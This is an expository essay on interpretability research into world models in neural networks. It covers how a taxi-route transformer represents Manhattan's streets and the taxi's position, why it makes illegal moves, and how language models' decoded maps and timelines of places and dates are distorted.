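Two routes that reach the same intersection, on the way to the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The compression test checks whether the network treats them alike. The network generates 30 continuations after one route, and the researchers check whether it also gives every token in them a probability above 0.01 after the other route. The score is the share of pairs that pass. (The chess test that Balogh and Jelasity designed avoids this kind of threshold.)

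A companion test, distinction, uses routes that lead to different situations. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are possible after route s₁ but not after s₂, and let L(s) be the set that the network accepts after s. The recall score is the share of B that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂:

recall = |B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|.

In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replace the network's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest, while making sure the taxi can still reach its destination. They then count the valid rides.

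| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different situations, but it treated equivalent routes differently in half the pairs. It handled moderate detours but failed on about half the rides when detours were very frequent. Vafa and colleagues attributed these failures to its faulty world model. The tests detect real differences between networks. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, which agrees with the other evidence about their board representations.

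The reconstructed map soon became an example in other fields. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites it in arguing that accurate predictions don't show that a model has learned the correct underlying structure. This is true, but a model may also have learned the structure and still predict inaccurately.

### Finding the map inside the network

In their 2026 preprint, Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the activations of the same random-walk network. They averaged the activations for each intersection, and these averages identify the taxi's position almost perfectly. They then subtracted the overall average from each one to give each intersection a direction.

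To find out whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi.

1. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same goal but in different directions.
2. They gave the network a ride that had just arrived at X.
3. At layer 11, they subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's.
4. They checked whether the network's top prediction was now the move that leads from T to the goal.

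The network chose that move in 93.0% of 200 such scenes, compared with 8.0% when the edit used random intersections and 0.0% without an edit. Beckmann and colleagues had used these scenes to choose the strength of the edit, so 93.0% may slightly overstate its effect. But across all 24,877 eligible scenes, the edit raised the average probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%, so the effect clearly extends beyond a few favourable cases.

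Teleportation shows that the network uses its record of position, but not that it represents which streets connect the intersections, because a table listing the best move for each combination of position and goal could pass the same test. Beckmann and colleagues therefore inserted one intersection's direction into an otherwise averaged input, added a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and in the top five for 93.3%.

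Beckmann and colleagues also fitted probes to predict the next intersection from the activations and a move. On intersections left out of the fitting, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes fitted to shuffled answers. The insertion test's lower score may not mean that streets are missing. In a smaller network, that test's top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% late in training while the probes became more accurate. They suspect that the test became less suitable because it supplies only one earlier position, while the network normally uses several.

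The network relies on earlier positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing those positions from the activations reduced the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing information about past moves reduced it only to 99.0%. The network evidently updates a running record of where the taxi is rather than retracing the ride from its origin at every move.

Another signal represents the direction of the goal. Beckmann and colleagues grouped rides by the compass bearing from the taxi to its destination and found a plane in the activations where the angle tracks that bearing, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi travelled roughly in the chosen direction. When they removed the plane, the network's success rate for goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. Position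 determines which moves are legal, and the goal signal helps the network choose among them. A taxi that never arrives may therefore have an accurate map and a correct position but no usable goal direction.

### Overlapping intersections

The network stores the intersections in superposition, meaning it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which represented more features when each feature was rarely active. Intersections suit superposition because a taxi is at only one of them at a time.

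A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. TaxiGPT has at least 4,516 intersection directions, and 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. On average, each direction is 48.1 degrees from its nearest neighbour. If the columns of a matrix W are the directions, WᵀW contains the overlap of each direction with every other. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how WᵀW has substantial off-diagonal entries when features share space. These entries measure interference, the amount by which activating one feature also activates another.

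We can work out how interference makes the network lose its place. Let uᵢ be the direction of intersection i, scaled to length 1, and let T be the true intersection. After subtracting the overall average, split the activations into a part of strength w along u_T and a remainder r at right angles to it. The activation of intersection i is then

w cos θᵢ + r · uᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between uᵢ and u_T. The activation of the true intersection is just w, so a wrong intersection becomes more active when

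r · uᵢ > w(1 − cos θᵢ).

For a neighbour at 48.1 degrees to win, the remainder must contribute about a third of w. Beckmann and colleagues raised weak signals to 509 in their repairs, and at that strength the remainder must contribute about 169. If w falls to 244, 81 is enough. With a weaker signal, less noise can therefore cause a slip, and intersections whose directions overlap less with the true one can also win.

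The position signal weakens when the goal is far away or the route is unlikely, and noise increases as the ride gets longer. Conditions are worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides fit this description, because the origin and destination are typically 9 moves apart, compared with 32 in the rides used for the reconstructed map. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test, such states made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues also caused the network to make illegal moves by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the position had been correct.

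### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the position signal just before each one. They then removed the noise from the part of the activations that represents position and measured how much this reduced the probability of illegal moves.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | State of the position signal | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
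| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one is most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones are also active | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is very weak, and the most active intersection barely overlaps with the true one | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | The position is noisy, and a signal that promotes stopping is active | 74% |

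In most of the remaining cases, the network assigned illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling selected one.

In fatal slips, the true and wrong intersections typically shared only a third of their legal moves. Removing the wrong intersection's activation eliminated 55% of the probability on illegal moves. In full corruption, the same edit eliminated only 34%, while strengthening the true position eliminated 75%. The main problem there seems to be that the true position has almost disappeared, rather than that one wrong intersection has replaced it. The boundary between fatal slips and full corruption is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on whether the cosine between the true and wrong directions exceeds 0.2.

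Give-up slips usually occur late in long rides. They are named after the stopping signal, but that signal doesn't seem to cause the illegal moves. In a small test of 32 rides, removing it made stopping less likely but barely changed the probability of an illegal move.

### Why many wrong positions do no harm

The network can represent the taxi's position wrongly and still produce a legal move. Suppose the taxi is at an intersection where it can go only north or east, and the network activates its representation of another intersection with the same two options. Any move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is then also legal at the true one.

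The network's layout makes this kind of mistake more likely than a harmful one. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this grouping by available moves "affordance packing". When the network recovered from a slip, the true and wrong intersections typically had the same legal moves.

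Counting illegal moves greatly underestimates how often the network misrepresents the taxi's position. On the long test rides, a wrong intersection was the most active one at 1.52% of steps. At that rate, 32 moves would contain about half a wrong position on average, while there was only about one illegal move for every twelve rides. The network returned to the correct intersection within five moves in 67.8% of cases, helped by its record of earlier positions.

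*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar arrangement in a small network trained on random walks through 4×4 grids. Its middle layers represented each place's coordinates, while its last layers grouped places by their available moves, with all the central squares in a single cluster. The Othello networks that tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike may also have represented individual boards.

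### Strengthening the position signal

If the map is accurate but the model has the wrong position, supplying the correct position should prevent many of its mistakes. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the activations at layer 11. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the number of failed rides fell by about two thirds. This is hard to reconcile with a badly distorted map, because a taxi that had the right position but the wrong streets would still make illegal turns.

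The other tests improved less. Success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so most of the failures on both tests remained. The edit may not have been strong enough to overcome the noise, but some rides may also have failed for reasons unrelated to position. On the detour test, for example, about 11% of rides in a larger sample ended with the taxi stopping in the wrong place.

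Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's poor performance on these tests to repeated detours, which kept the taxi far from its goal on a very unlikely route, where the position signal weakens. A forced detour did not disturb the signal more than one of the network's own moves did.

The compression test covered 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the network had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. The errors came later, as the continuations grew long. With the routes fixed and only the goal moved, the score fell from 0.983 for goals 1 to 4 moves away to 0.167 for goals 61 to 99 moves away. The starting positions were still correct in 99.8% of cases.

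This drop is less surprising because the scoring is strict. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If disagreements were independent, a rate of one in about 1,400 moves would reduce the score to 0.167. A network can also get a high score by making the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, one of the smaller networks scored 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

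Training could also make the position signal more reliable. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that training puts little pressure on transformers to compress a ride into a current state, because attention lets them look up any earlier token. They therefore trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found that this network had the wrong position at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for a network of the same size trained only to predict moves. The share of legal rides rose only slightly, from 96.7% to 97.3%, perhaps because most of the prevented position errors would have been harmless.

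### Two representations with two targets

Beckmann and colleagues call the failures misrecruitment. In their view, the network has the right representations of intersections and streets but fails to activate the right one at the right time. On Cummins's account, however, activating the representation of the wrong intersection is a misrepresentation, because the network's state is supposed to represent where the taxi is and instead represents somewhere else. The error is unforced, because the network has a direction for the true intersection and could have activated it.

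These descriptions are compatible if we distinguish the network's standing map from its representation of the current position.

| | Standing map | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The intersection directions, and the way each move leads from one to another | The activations at this point in this ride |
| Target | The streets of Manhattan | The intersection the taxi has reached |
| Example of an error | A move always leads to the wrong next intersection | The network activates the wrong intersection on this ride |
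| Where the error should recur | At the same corner, even on short and ordinary rides | On long or unlikely rides, at many different corners |

A driver with a perfect street map can still misrepresent the car's position on it, and a wrong turn that follows is not evidence that the map is wrong. "Misrecruitment" refers to how the error arises, and "misrepresentation" to the kind of error it is. The pattern of where mistakes occur and the success of the repair both suggest that the model made most of its illegal moves because it misrepresented its current position. Its map may still contain a few errors. For 0.6% of intersections, the average activations implied the wrong set of legal moves, and a researcher could check whether illegal moves keep recurring there on short rides.

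The standing map's overlapping directions make the intersections easy to confuse, so a less crowded layout would probably prevent some errors. But the overlap is a feature of the map's format and doesn't misrepresent the streets. Like Cummins's crowded atlas page, the map is accurate but hard to use.

Researchers assemble the standing map from many separate rides, so it may not be a structural representation. For Shea, as with the bee dances, that depends on whether the system uses the relations among the map's parts. TaxiGPT works out the current intersection largely from earlier positions and the latest move, so it uses the relation between one intersection and the next. The street connections therefore seem to meet Shea's condition, but nobody has shown that the network uses the geographic distances that a probe can also recover.

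Silent slips are the hardest of the four failures to classify. If the state represents only the most active intersection, its content is correct and later layers misuse it. But those layers respond to every active intersection, adding a little support for the moves that are legal at each one. If content depends on how later layers read the state, as Millikan and Shea hold, the state wrongly represents the taxi as mostly at the true intersection and partly at others. A read-out that reports only the most active intersection misses this error. It seems better to describe silent slips as errors in the state, because removing the noise from the position signal eliminated 90% of the probability on illegal moves without any change to the later layers.

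When the state is fully corrupted, it may no longer clearly represent any position. We could call this a temporary absence of a position representation, though the network as a whole can represent positions.

Vafa and colleagues were still right about the network's behaviour. By their definition, a network recovers a world model only if it accepts exactly the sequences that are possible in that world, and TaxiGPT doesn't. But they mistakenly treated the map reconstructed from the routes as the map inside the network. Their verdict may be more accurate for the two networks trained on shortest paths. Street probes on those networks were right only 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, partly because even the current position was hard to read.

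### Maps that a network builds but does not use

TaxiGPT uses its map on almost every ride. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that form an accurate map but mostly fail to use it. They call a representation inert if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

They assigned unrelated common words to the positions in a grid or along a line, then gave the models a long sequence of words from neighbouring positions. The models had to infer the layout from this sequence alone. To measure whether they had, the researchers compared the distance between two words' activations, hᵢ and hⱼ, with the number of steps between their positions, Gᵢ and Gⱼ:

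Corr(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, |Gᵢ − Gⱼ|₁).

This correlation generally rose as the sequence grew longer, so the activations came to mirror the layout. When the sequence appeared at the start of the model's own reply, four open-weight models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When it appeared in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word, they did poorly. The activations mirrored the layout about equally well in both cases, so a less accurate map can't explain the difference.

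In another task, the models had to learn a rule, such as "go two places down the grid", from a few examples and apply it to a new word. On 4×4 grids, they were right about 40% of the time. For rules that moved only one place, picking a random neighbour would have been right 33% of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so those models could learn the rule.

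The accurate map was in the activations for the original sequence. When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their activations mirrored the grid less well. The models had apparently failed to carry the map forward to where they needed it to answer. As with the taxi, whether we diagnose faulty use of an accurate map or a degraded map depends on which state we examine. Lepori and colleagues inferred that the maps were inert mainly from the models' poor performance, and didn't edit the maps to test for a causal role. Without such a test, a weak influence on the answers is hard to distinguish from none.

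The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models did better than the open-weight ones on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they couldn't tell whether the models lacked maps or had them but didn't use them. Newer models may do better.

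A network can learn to use a map that it builds from its input. Baumgartner and colleagues gave the places in each of their grids new names, so their random-walk network had to work out each map from scratch. It completed closed loops of moves perfectly. For loops of four or more moves, erasing the directions of earlier moves ruined its performance if done in the early layers, but made no difference from the eighth layer onwards, when its record of position was enough. Unlike the language models, it had been trained on a million such grids, and the test closely resembled its training.

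### One city and a closed world

Beckmann and colleagues traced the causes of failure in detail for only one large network, trained on one city. Manhattan's regular grid gives many intersections the same legal moves, which probably makes harmless confusions more common than in a city with an irregular layout. The results come from a preprint, and other groups have not yet repeated the interventions.

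The taxi's world is also unusually simple. It has a finite number of intersections, and each legal move leads to exactly one of them, so researchers can calculate the true position after every move and add it to the activations. They often can't do this for a language model answering an open question, because they don't know which internal state would be correct. Even if they find an accurate map of the world in such a model, they may have no independent way to tell which part of it the model should be using.

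## Distorted geography and dates in language models

For most open questions, researchers can't say what internal state a language model ought to have, but they can compare a map or timeline decoded from the model with known facts, such as where Reno is or when Mozart died. These maps and timelines contain many distortions. Some come from the probes used to decode them, and some may come from the way people write about places and periods.

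### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

The best-known study is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). It used existing language models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and trained only linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark ran newspaper headlines and the names of places, people and works through each model and recorded the activations at the last token. The probes then predicted a latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. Williams mistakenly describes Gurnee and Tegmark as training the language models on text about dates and locations, which would make the probes' success far less surprising.

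The table's two error columns are for the largest model, Llama-2-70B. They give the share of other items that the probe put closer to an item's true position than it put the item itself, so guessing would score 0.5. "Held out" means the probe was fitted without any items from that item's country, state, borough, century, decade or year.

| Material | Items | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error | Error, held out |
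|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

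Leaving a century out of the probes' training data barely affected the timeline, but leaving out a country more than doubled the error on the world map. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that the network might instead store only a hierarchy of memberships, such as being in Europe or in France.

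"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also tests whether the network uses this information. In Llama-2-7B, the activity of a single neuron tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. When the network was given a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", holding this neuron at different values changed which decade the network predicted. When a neuron that tracked location was set to zero, the ten predictions that worsened most were all in descriptions of climate.

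Gary Marcus accepted the results in *muddles about models* but objected that correlations with space or time are not "causal, semantic models". The date neuron is partial evidence against this objection, since changing it changes the output. But it is one neuron, and nobody in the study edited the decoded map as a whole. The climate result also leaves it unclear whether a neuron that seems to track latitude actually tracks climate zones. The two would look alike in most places, but a climate neuron should misplace Quito, which is almost on the equator but cool because of its altitude.

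### A map of how places are written about

A network could produce much of this map without representing locations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors, without running the names through a network. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For the same places and historical figures, the probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

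Llama-2 does considerably better on both, but Barenholtz found that its advantage consisted mostly of putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every representation ordered items poorly within a country or century. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so that two towns with the same name have different vectors. These matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death, although they were available for only 63% of the historical figures.

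*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and that the same holds for words about time. It proves that word vectors trained on such text acquire a corresponding geometry, so the arrangement of place-name vectors resembles a map of the places. It also reports similar patterns in larger networks.

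A map of real locations and one based on word statistics should disagree where writers connect distant places or neglect neighbouring ones, so a probe's errors are more informative than its overall score. A researcher could fit the same probe to word vectors and to a network's activations, then check whether it misplaces the same cities in the same direction in both. If it does, the error probably comes from word associations or from the probe. Williams's test, which adjusts the activations towards the real locations and then towards the word statistics, could show which of the two the activations represent.

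### Squeezed maps and displaced regions

The most direct way to diagnose a distortion is to compare it with the network's answers about distance, direction or order. If the network relies on the distorted map, its answers should contain matching errors.

Because a least-squares probe shrinks a map by a factor of roughly R², the 70B model's world map should look about 9% too small even if the network stores every place correctly, and sparse data should pull obscure places further toward the centre. If the network's own map is also compressed by 9% and the network relies on it for distances, its answer for the distance from London to Sydney would be roughly 15,500 kilometres instead of about 17,000. Correct answers about many such pairs would suggest that the probe causes the shrinkage, or that the network doesn't use its compressed map for distances.

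Displaced regions are harder to diagnose, because the probe can create or hide a displacement. Suppose a network represents Australia as too close to Britain because writers often mention the two together. If the probe is fitted with Australian places, it can learn to add the missing distance to anything marked as Australian, and the decoded map will look right. If it is fitted without them, it has to extrapolate and may misplace Australia even when the network represents its position correctly.

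Perth is about 14,500 kilometres from London and 3,000 from Jakarta. If the network's answers consistently underestimate distances from Australian cities to Britain and overestimate those to Indonesia, the displacement isn't just in the probe. If the word vectors show the same pattern, the text is the likely cause. Whether the network's state is then wrong depends on whether it is supposed to represent the places or the text about them.

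### Uneven accuracy by country

The data used to fit a probe can make some countries look better represented than others. Gurnee and Tegmark took their world places from English Wikipedia, keeping only those whose pages had at least 5,000 views over three years. They warn that this favours the English-speaking world, and that Britain has far more railway stations in the data than any other country. A probe fitted to this data therefore has more British examples to learn from. Locatelli and colleagues reduced a similar imbalance in their photographs by dividing the world into cells and taking at most five images from each. If a gap between countries disappears when each contributes the same number of places, it probably came from how the probe was fitted.

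Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they need no probe. *GPSBench*, by Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), is a collection of 57,800 questions, 30% of which are reserved for testing. The researchers evaluated 14 language models with no access to maps or other tools. Some questions gave coordinates and required only calculation, while others required knowledge of places.

Accuracy differed between regions mainly in the second group, where it averaged 75.8% for North America and 59.6% for East Asia. It varied much less on calculations such as distance. The hardest task involving places was naming the city at given coordinates. Models succeeded 14.7% of the time in North America and 2.6% in South Asia, and the best model succeeded 23.0% of the time overall. Newer models may do better, but the pattern suggests that the regional gap comes from the models' knowledge of places rather than their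 arithmetic.

In these percentages, naming the town next to the correct one counts as the same error as naming a town 500 kilometres away. Regions with many towns close together could therefore look worse even if the models' errors in kilometres were no larger.

The kind of mistake a model makes can help distinguish sparse training data from a displaced internal map. Truong and colleagues found that models often answered with a famous city in the right country or region. With sparse data, we would expect this from a model that has learned roughly where the coordinates are but not which smaller towns are there. A displaced map should instead shift many places in a region the same way.

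Models also confused places that share a name. In a question about which town in a list was farthest from the others, one model took "Rye" to be the town in England when it was the one in Australia. A decoded location in southern England would be accurate for the English town. The model would have a correct map but the wrong town, much as TaxiGPT has an accurate street map but loses track of the taxi's position. Adding "Australia" to the name should correct this mistake but not a wrong location stored for the Australian town.

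### Compressed and shifted dates

A probe compresses a timeline the same way it compresses a map, by pulling dates toward the average. With an R² of 0.835, someone who died 500 years before the average date should appear to have died about 420 years before it. The compression may be greater for ancient figures, since there are fewer of them to learn from. The dataset includes up to 350 people per decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000 but averages only about 125, so many decades must fall well short of the limit.

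In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered meaningful chronological and geographic structure by projecting the vectors that embedding models output. They didn't fit a probe, so least squares can't have pulled their results towards an average date. Their method suits questions about order, but a compressed timeline can still have every event in the right order. To detect compression in the network itself, a researcher would need the network's answers about how many years separate two events.

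The probe is also a common cause of shifted dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probe for creative works without one of the less common types, such as books or films, the error for the missing type rose from 0.159 to 0.271 in the largest model, though the works stayed mostly in the right order. This is probably because the types are unevenly spread over time, so a probe fitted to the others starts from the wrong average date. If adding a few works of the missing type to the fitting data removes the shift, there is no reason to attribute it to the network.

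A date read from a network can also look wrong because the network represents a different date from the one being probed for. Haydn lived from 1732 to 1809 and Mozart from 1756 to 1791. Suppose the network records roughly when each composer was active, which we approximate by the midpoint of his life, 1770.5 for Haydn and 1773.5 for Mozart. A probe fitted to years of death would add about half an average lifetime to both, so it would date Mozart's death three years after Haydn's, although Mozart died 18 years before Haydn. The probe would make this error even if the network accurately represented when both composers were active.

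This explanation predicts that the decoded year of death should be about five years too early for every extra ten years that a person lived. Researchers could test this on the existing data, which include years of birth. If the network's answer also puts Haydn's death first, the network may have no separate record of when the two people died, or it may be using the wrong record. If it gives both years of death correctly, the mistake in the decoded timeline comes from the researcher's choice of label.

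The experiment with the date neuron comes closest to linking an internal timeline with the network's answers. It shows that changing an internal quantity can change the date the network predicts, but it doesn't show whether the network's answer is also ten years too late when the probe dates a song ten years too late.

### Reno and San Diego

Reno, Nevada (about 39.5°N, 119.8°W), is northwest of San Diego, California (about 32.7°N, 117.2°W), although Nevada is mostly east of California. In a 1978 experiment by Stevens and Coupe, most participants in San Diego thought Reno was to the northeast. The psychologists suggested that people remember where the states are and use that to work out the direction between cities.

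In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked three models 14 questions about the direction from one city to another. They chose seven of the questions because the cities' states, countries or continents might suggest the wrong direction. GPT-4 scored 32.9% on those seven and 85.7% on the rest. On one of the 14 questions, which each model was asked ten times, GPT-3.5 was right eight times, GPT-4 twice and Llama-2 never, and the usual wrong answer was northeast.

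The target answers to three of the seven questions are problematic because they depend on what "direction" means. The researchers counted "northwest" as wrong for the direction from Rome to Philadelphia because Philadelphia is slightly farther south. But the shortest route starts out about 60 degrees west of north, so "northwest" is correct if direction means the initial heading. The most common "wrong" answers for Monaco to Chicago and Portland to Toronto are also correct in this sense. *GPSBench* uses this definition. One of its sample questions asks for the bearing from a point at 49°N near Vancouver to one at 6°N in West Africa, and the expected answer is northeast.

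All three models scored zero on these three questions. Excluding them raises GPT-4's score to 58%, GPT-3.5's to 28% and Llama-2's to 13%. These scores are still well below those on the ordinary questions, so the effect persists, though only four pairs of cities remain. The Reno question is unaffected because the answer is northwest under both meanings.

To find the cause of the Reno mistake, a researcher would decode both longitudes from the network that gave the answer.

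| Decoded map | Network's answer | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reno west of San Diego | Northeast | Faulty use, or an answer that doesn't come from this map |
| Reno east of San Diego | Northeast | A real error about location, or knowledge only of the states |
| Reno east of San Diego | Northwest | Decoding error, or a map that the network doesn't use here |

Noise can reverse the two cities, but shrinkage alone can't, because it multiplies all differences in longitude by the same positive number. Suppose the longitudes of American places have a standard deviation of 13 degrees, and the probe has the R² of 0.864 that Gurnee and Tegmark report for US places. The true gap of 2.6 degrees shrinks to about 2.2 on average, while individual readings vary by about 4.5 degrees. If the errors for the two cities are independent, the probe will reverse them about 36% of the time. One reversed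 pair is therefore very weak evidence, and a researcher would need many pairs of the same kind.

Even a match between the decoded map and the network's answer can mislead. A network might encode which state each city is in but not where in the state it lies. A probe fitted to true coordinates would then place San Diego near the average longitude of Californian places, perhaps 119.5°W, and Reno near the average for Nevada, perhaps 117°W. The decoded map would show Reno east of San Diego, and the network, using only the states, would answer "northeast". The map and the answer would agree even though the network had no representation of Reno's own location that could be wrong.

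Questions about two cities in the same state can show whether a network has information only about which state each city is in. Las Vegas, at about 115.1°W, is also in Nevada, so such a network would have no basis for placing Reno west of it. The three models that Fulman and colleagues tested did well on two questions of this kind about Texas. All three always gave the right direction from Dallas to San Antonio, so they had at least some information finer than states. A final check is to change the network's representation of Reno's longitude. If moving it west changes the answer from northeast to northwest, and equal changes in other directions don't, the network was probably using a wrong location.

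A model's answers about geography might also come from separate facts about pairs of cities. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models two relationships, such as who was whose daughter, and asked about a third that followed from them. By recombining activations from different prompts, they found that the models mainly stored the relationships as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in a single coordinate system in advance. These relationships came from the prompt, not from training, but a network could store geographic facts in a similar way.

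Suppose a network's answers place Reno west of Los Angeles, Los Angeles west of San Diego, and Reno east of San Diego. No set of longitudes fits all three answers, so the network can't be reading them from one consistent map, and it would be a mistake to look for a misplaced city on such a map.

None of these studies compares the displacement in a decoded map with the displacement in the same network's answers, city by city. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded locations without asking the models for directions, and Fulman and colleagues did the reverse. Fulman and colleagues found that models could recall accurate coordinates when prompted, and that GPT-4 printed the correct ones for Portland and Toronto but still gave a direction they counted as wrong. This looks like faulty use of accurate coordinates, though the answer may have been the direction in which to set off.

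Other evidence makes it plausible that models use their spatial representations incorrectly. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) studied models on more abstract spatial tasks and found that edits to the middle layers reliably shifted their answers, but that probes for spatial information were much less accurate in the final layers. It describes this information as only weakly integrated into the models' decisions. In *GPSBench*, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on bearings when given the coordinates. If a model that good at the calculation still gets Reno's direction wrong, it has probably recalled the wrong coordinates or not done the calculation at all. Asking it for the coordinates first, and then for the direction, would help show which.

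### Is the distortion forced?

An error is forced, in Cummins's sense, if the system has no internal state that would have been correct. If a network could represent only which US state each city is in, its error about Reno would be forced. A network that can produce Reno's longitude, 119.8°W, seems to have a suitable internal state available, which would make the error unforced. However, it may have memorised the digits as text without connecting them to whatever it uses for directions.

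Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that networks store locations in a hierarchical mesh, with each place represented as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. If they are right, errors smaller than the spacing of the finest mesh could still be avoidable, since a mixture can fall between reference points. Errors would be unavoidable only where the network can't combine the points finely enough. A larger model might have more reference points, which would fit the higher R² for New York City in the 70B model.

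Latitude and longitude force a distortion of their own. Cartographers measure local stretching with Tissot's indicatrix, the ellipse that a tiny circle on the ground becomes on a map. Cao and Mai (2026), in *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders*, adapted it to networks that turn coordinates into long lists of numbers. Let f(p) be the output for location p, and let δ be a small movement north and east in kilometres. If J is the matrix of rates at which the output changes with each kilometre, then

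‖f(p + δ) − f(p)‖² ≈ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀJ.

The eigenvalues of G, λ₁ ≥ λ₂, are the squares of the greatest and least stretching, so the ratio A = √(λ₁/λ₂) measures how uneven the stretching is. When A = 1, moving a kilometre in any direction changes the output by the same amount.

Suppose an encoder outputs latitude φ and longitude in degrees. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a kilometre east covers more degrees than a kilometre north, and A = 1/cos φ, which is about 1.3 at Reno and 2 at 60°N. Training could not remove this distortion while the output remained latitude and longitude. An encoder that output three-dimensional positions on a globe would have A = 1 everywhere. *There is a globe in your LLM* fits probes to these positions, which also avoids the jump in longitude in the Pacific. Even when a researcher's probe flattens the Earth, the language model need not, because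 its activations have thousands of dimensions.

Cao and Mai measured distortion in 13 released versions of five kinds of encoder by comparing outputs at equal distances in 32 directions. In GeoCLIP, the stretching closely followed the map projection applied to its input, with a correlation of 0.88. The other encoders followed their inputs weakly or moderately. GeoCLIP's distortion therefore seems to come largely from the projection, although the learned layers after it could in principle have undone it. Retraining GeoCLIP with a different projection would show whether the distortion changes with the input.

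The method was applied to location encoders, not language models, and it would be difficult to use on the latter. An encoder accepts any coordinates, so a researcher can move the input one kilometre east. A language model usually receives a place name, and there may be no named place one kilometre east of Reno. Using nearby towns instead would mix differences in location with differences in size, history and fame.

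Giving the model coordinates as text creates another problem, since nearby coordinates may share few tokens and distant ones may share many, as Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three language models on text from Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and withheld whole areas from training. (Gurnee and Tegmark had withheld regions only from the probe's training data.) Coordinates written as text worked best for recalling descriptions from the training areas. In the withheld areas, a continuous encoding that places nearby locations close together produced better descriptions.

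The models had equally little data about the withheld areas in both cases, so a lack of data can't explain the whole difference. The form of the input evidently made some errors more likely but not inevitable, since a model reading coordinates as text could still learn which ones are close together. But Chu and colleagues scored the wording of the descriptions, so their results don't show whether the models had placed the locations too far east, placed them too close to the centre or given them no definite position.
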